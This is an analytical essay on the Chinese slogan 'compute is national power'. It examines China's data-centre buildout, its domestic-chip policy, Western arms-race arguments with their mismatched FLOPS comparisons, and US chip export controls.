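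China is building computing capacity faster than its companies are adopting AI. Just over 30% of its larger manufacturers use AI, by the ministry's figures in 周 and 唐, so most of them gain little directly from the new capacity. Users also do not need to own the machines. CAICT describes how Longyou, a county in Zhejiang, set up a service that draws on servers in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and elsewhere instead of building its own large data centre. The service cut local companies' computing costs by an average of 25%.

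Energy is less of a constraint in China than in many countries, since computing centres use less than 2% of its electricity and wind and solar capacity is growing quickly. Chips are a tighter constraint. CAICT says the country still relies heavily on imported advanced processors, which outperform its own.

Beijing appears willing to give up some compute to reduce that dependence. Tao reports that new guidelines require government-supported data centres to use only domestic chips, and to replace foreign chips in projects already under way. Since this means swapping faster chips for slower ones, the government probably does not take the slogan literally.

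## How do Western analysts use the slogan in arguments about an AI arms race?

Western analysts do not seem to quote the slogan. A handful of web searches found no report, testimony, article or post that reproduces 算力即国力 or a close translation, though they could easily have missed a social media post or a paywalled paper. Analysts who believe that China and the United States are in an AI arms race instead cite East Data West Computing, official capacity targets and ministers' remarks. Many also equate compute with power without citing a Chinese source.

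### The closest matches

The closest Western wording to the slogan comes from Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University, who studies Chinese data centres. In AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), he says that official Chinese texts already described computing power as "correlated with national power" before ChatGPT appeared. AFP does not name the texts. One may be the 2021 white paper by the think tank CAICT, which, in CSET's translation, calls computing power "a new focus of global strategic competition" and says that it correlates with countries' level of economic development. If Stokols meant this paper, "national power" is his paraphrase.

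AFP's article is about rural Guizhou, where data centres have brought roads and some jobs but the province is deep in debt. It uses Stokols's remark to help explain why construction continues despite the debt, not to argue for an arms race.

In Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?*, Stokols writes that the project is framed as boosting China's "national computing power". This phrase is easy to mistake for the slogan, but "national" here only indicates whose computing power it is.

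Ministers' statements are also weaker than the slogan. The strongest is Liu Liehong's line about "the core productive force for a country", quoted in the South China Morning Post. Another article in the newspaper quotes Jin Zhuanglong, then industry minister, calling computing power "the cornerstone of digitisation". The article presents his remark as part of China's response to American technology curbs, but the quoted words are about digitisation.

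Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, says China has "formally recognised" compute as a "key productive force". The source is an article on the central government's website, which is weak evidence of formal recognition. Hanso also cites Chinese military assessments that the side with more compute will have the advantage in "intelligent warfare". This claim is closer to the idea that compute is national power, in the military sense, but the title of the 2021 source article lists compute as one of three deciding factors, along with connectivity and cognitive power.

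### What analysts cite instead

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* (2026) opens with the 2022 launch of East Data West Computing, which it calls a cornerstone of Xi Jinping's ambition to dominate AI. Its second paragraph turns to what the historian Niall Ferguson calls "the most dangerous arms race in history". The article exaggerates the project's original link with AI, since planners in 2021 meant the western hubs mainly for storage, backup and offline analysis. But AI was already on the government's agenda. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for AI supercomputing centres and, by Hanso's count, referred to computation 64 times.

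Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) makes a much more detailed case. Strider is a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American non-profit that works on long-term competitiveness. Their researchers identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 operating and 101 only announced. The combined capacity of 184 of them came to more than 750 EFLOPS, so the researchers concluded that China would exceed its 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS for AI. They also linked 88 of the 856 organisations involved to the Chinese armed forces, the defence industry or US sanctions. They conclude that the United States must "match the urgency" of China's strategy.

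Comparing Strider's total of 750 EFLOPS with the official target of 105 is probably wrong. According to Hanso, the target is in FP32, but Chinese AI centres often state their capacity in FP16. CAICT's FP16 figure for China's intelligent compute in March 2025 was 748 EFLOPS, almost the same as Strider's total. If Strider's total is also in FP16, and the chips have the same sixteenfold difference between formats as Nvidia's A100, it equals about 47 EFLOPS in FP32. That is less than half the target, even with the unbuilt centres included.

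The military links are real but hard to interpret. Hanso found them at six or more of the 25 listed companies investing in East Data West Computing, but three of those are China's big state telecom operators, which would be involved in any national data network, whatever its purpose.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses the same Chinese plan to argue that America is far ahead. Harithas multiplies 2.21 million Nvidia H100 chips by 4 petaflops each to get 8,840 EFLOPS, roughly 30 times China's overall target of 300. But Nvidia's 4-petaflop rating is for 8-bit arithmetic under favourable conditions. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second, so the same chips would provide 148 EFLOPS, about half of China's target. The thirtyfold ratio is therefore meaningless, although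 the lower figure doesn't put China ahead, because China's target includes ordinary servers.

Harithas also suggests that the target may be a "calculated feint", set low to avoid provoking Washington. He offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. Any target supports the idea of a race if a high one is read as a sign of ambition and a low one as a sign of concealment.

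### Does the slogan show what Beijing intends?

None of these authors starts from the slogan, but someone who did could argue as follows:

1. Beijing equates compute with national power.
2. It will therefore race to build as much compute as it can.
3. The United States must therefore build more, or keep advanced chips out of China.

The slogan is poor evidence for the first step, because it has not turned up in any central document. Even an official slogan backed by ministries and money, such as "Eastern Data, Western Compute", can mislead. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* uses CAICT data to list the ten provinces and cities with the most compute, and the top three, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, are all on the east coast. Of the project's four remote hubs, only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia make the list. "Fake" is too strong, since half of the eight hubs were always near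 big cities, but anyone who relied on the project's name would have looked for much of China's compute in the wrong places.

Slogans can still affect what people do. In *« Données à l'Est, calcul à l'Ouest »*, published in the French geopolitics journal *Hérodote*, Opalinski (2026) argues that official descriptions of compute guide planning decisions and shape local officials' strategies. On this view, an official slogan matters because a provincial governor can use it to judge what Beijing is likely to support. A phrase from a Taiwanese radio programme or a local news site has no such authority.

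### Is China racing?

Investment and chip policy are better evidence of intentions than words, because they cost money. Some of this evidence supports the second step. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who according to CSIS heads the Party's science and technology commission, toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that he called for self-reliance and for domestic hardware and software that are easy to use, not merely usable. According to George Washington University, Strider's chief executive, Greg Levesque, has inferred from China's construction that its leaders see "an existential race".

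The sums involved suggest a less frantic effort in China, with American companies spending far more. Stokols reports in Sinocities that the planning commission estimated the total cost of East Data West Computing at 400–500 billion yuan, or $56–70 billion. In congressional testimony in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan said that Microsoft had invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025 alone. He said that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion in three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese companies back, so their lower spending does not prove that they lack ambition.

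Xi has also warned provincial governments not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" when developing new industries, according to Tom's Hardware, at a time when China had many idle data centres. Beijing requires the data centres it supports to use domestic chips. This is consistent with long-term rivalry, but the aim seems to be compute that no foreign government can cut off, rather than as much compute as possible right away.

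### Regional policy with a security side

Hanso describes East Data West Computing as a domestic policy and finds that many local governments overbuilt. A Beijing trade association reported that only 34–41% of the racks in three western clusters were in use. Many of the centres stored data instead of processing it, so Chinese analysts coined the name "Eastern Data Western Storage" (东数西存). Network charges are one reason, since a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the total cost of a computing job. Local officials' pursuit of subsidies explains this pattern better than a drive for military advantage.

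But Hanso concedes much of the security case. The network could supply compute for military AI, including near-real-time simulations that help commanders choose weapons and routes of attack. Hanso also calls the network a tool for closing the computing gap with the United States and urges the West to watch it closely.

Opalinski interprets the project as territorial planning, complicated by competition between provinces. Guangxi, a southern region that Beijing did not choose as a hub, is building data centres anyway to avoid losing out to neighbouring Guizhou and Yunnan. This duplicates capacity that Beijing wanted to plan centrally. In the north-west, average occupancy was at most 30% in 2022, compared with more than 65% in the east.

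Opalinski's main concession concerns Guizhou, which officials present as a "digital strongbox" for copies of national databases, far from the exposed coast. The idea recalls Mao's "third front", which moved defence industry inland so that China could survive a war with the United States or the Soviet Union. This security motive is defensive, since a government might want backups in the mountains even if it had no interest in overtaking anyone. But Opalinski also says Chinese planners think they cannot win the AI race without a well-distributed computing network.

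Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan*, traces the project to efforts by Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, to become a centre for cloud computing. He expects China to remain behind the United States even if it completes all the planned investment. He still calls the redistribution of data centres "a strategic economic and geopolitical move", so he too accepts that rivalry is part of the motive.

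### The same equation in English

The third step does not depend on the other two, because the United States might want more compute even if Beijing had no interest in it. Most Western authors argue directly from the value of compute. In 2020, three years before the earliest known use of the slogan, CSET published a commentary criticizing American policymakers for discussing data and algorithms while treating compute as "a boring commodity". In congressional testimony published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, a witness came very close to the slogan by calling a country's total compute "a key determinant of its technological capabilities", both economic and military. The witness used this claim to argue for denying China advanced chips. A 2025 opinion piece from RealClearWire describes compute as "the foundation of 21st-century power".

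In the CSIS paper, Harithas treats compute as the main measure of technological competition between the two countries because advanced AI needs ever more of it. Training a leading model took about 25,000 graphics processors in 2023 and could take millions by 2030. He says strategic planners expect that whichever country first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, will dominate for a century.

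The best objection comes from the same paper, where Harithas writes that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match its American rivals. He thinks it probably can for now. This undermines East Data West Computing as evidence. He treats the national network as a way of centralising compute, but software that schedules jobs across scattered data centres does not turn them into one training cluster. He also notes reports that China has begun training models across several sites, and the objection would be weaker if such training worked at the largest scale.

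Lennart Heim makes a broader economic argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected China to match American models that year, because a country with less compute can still concentrate it on a few important projects. What it cannot do is run as many AI systems. Heim compares these systems to "virtual employees" and reasons that a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. Their work would raise productivity and innovation, and so strengthen what he calls "the underlying factors of national power". In simple terms:

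AI workers = compute available to run them ÷ compute each worker needs

The second term weakens the conclusion. If Chinese systems could do the same job with a third of the compute, a tenfold American lead would shrink to about threefold. The workers must also have useful work to do, which depends on companies reorganising around them. Heim accepts that deployment at scale is the real test, but this requires more than compute. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) objects that a narrow focus on chips, models and cloud services makes the United States' position look better than it is, because these are its strengths.

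*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, compares compute to oil and steel. Like them, it is scarce, concentrated in a few hands, controllable, and useful to both the economy and the armed forces. The paper considers the objection that scarcity makes Chinese companies more efficient, which John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution raised after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Villasenor worried that China would eventually have both efficient algorithms and its own advanced chips.

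The author replies that efficiency has never reduced demand for compute, because developers use the savings to train larger models and serve more users. The author adds that countries would be putting tariffs on AI chips if having less compute were an advantage. The first argument is convincing, but the second is much weaker now that Beijing bars foreign chips from data centres it supports. Beijing is doing this to build up its own suppliers, which is what worried Villasenor.

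Another weakness of the oil comparison is that denying a rival an important resource may lead the rival to fight for it. The author cites the American oil embargo of 1941 as an example of successful control over a strategic resource, but historians commonly count that embargo among the reasons Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later.

### Restricting the chips

American chip controls are the clearest example of a policy based on the premise that compute matters. The United States banned exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, before the earliest known use of the slogan, so the slogan cannot have prompted the policy. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

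Miller (2025), also testifying to the Senate, cited median estimates that in 2026 and 2027 China would be able to make less than 5% as many advanced chips as the West. He called access to only 5% of the world's AI compute "a major roadblock" for China. But China also has imported chips and can rent others abroad, so it has access to more compute than its own production provides. Miller acknowledged a more basic risk to the American lead, that compute could become a less important input to AI.

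Chinese companies have also found ways around the export controls. Heim reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, which gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s. Opalinski describes how iFlytek, a company on a US blacklist, used advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, through American cloud services such as Amazon's. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was then before Congress.

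A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely.

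The American rule is based on who uses a machine, even if it is outside China, whereas China's national compute totals count machines inside the country regardless of user. If Moonshot can train a model on rented chips overseas, Chinese companies have more compute available to them than there is in China.

Restrictions may also strengthen the beliefs they are meant to counter, because when Washington treats compute as a source of national power, Beijing has more reason to do the same. The South China Morning Post linked Jin's call for faster construction to Beijing's search for self-sufficiency under American pressure.
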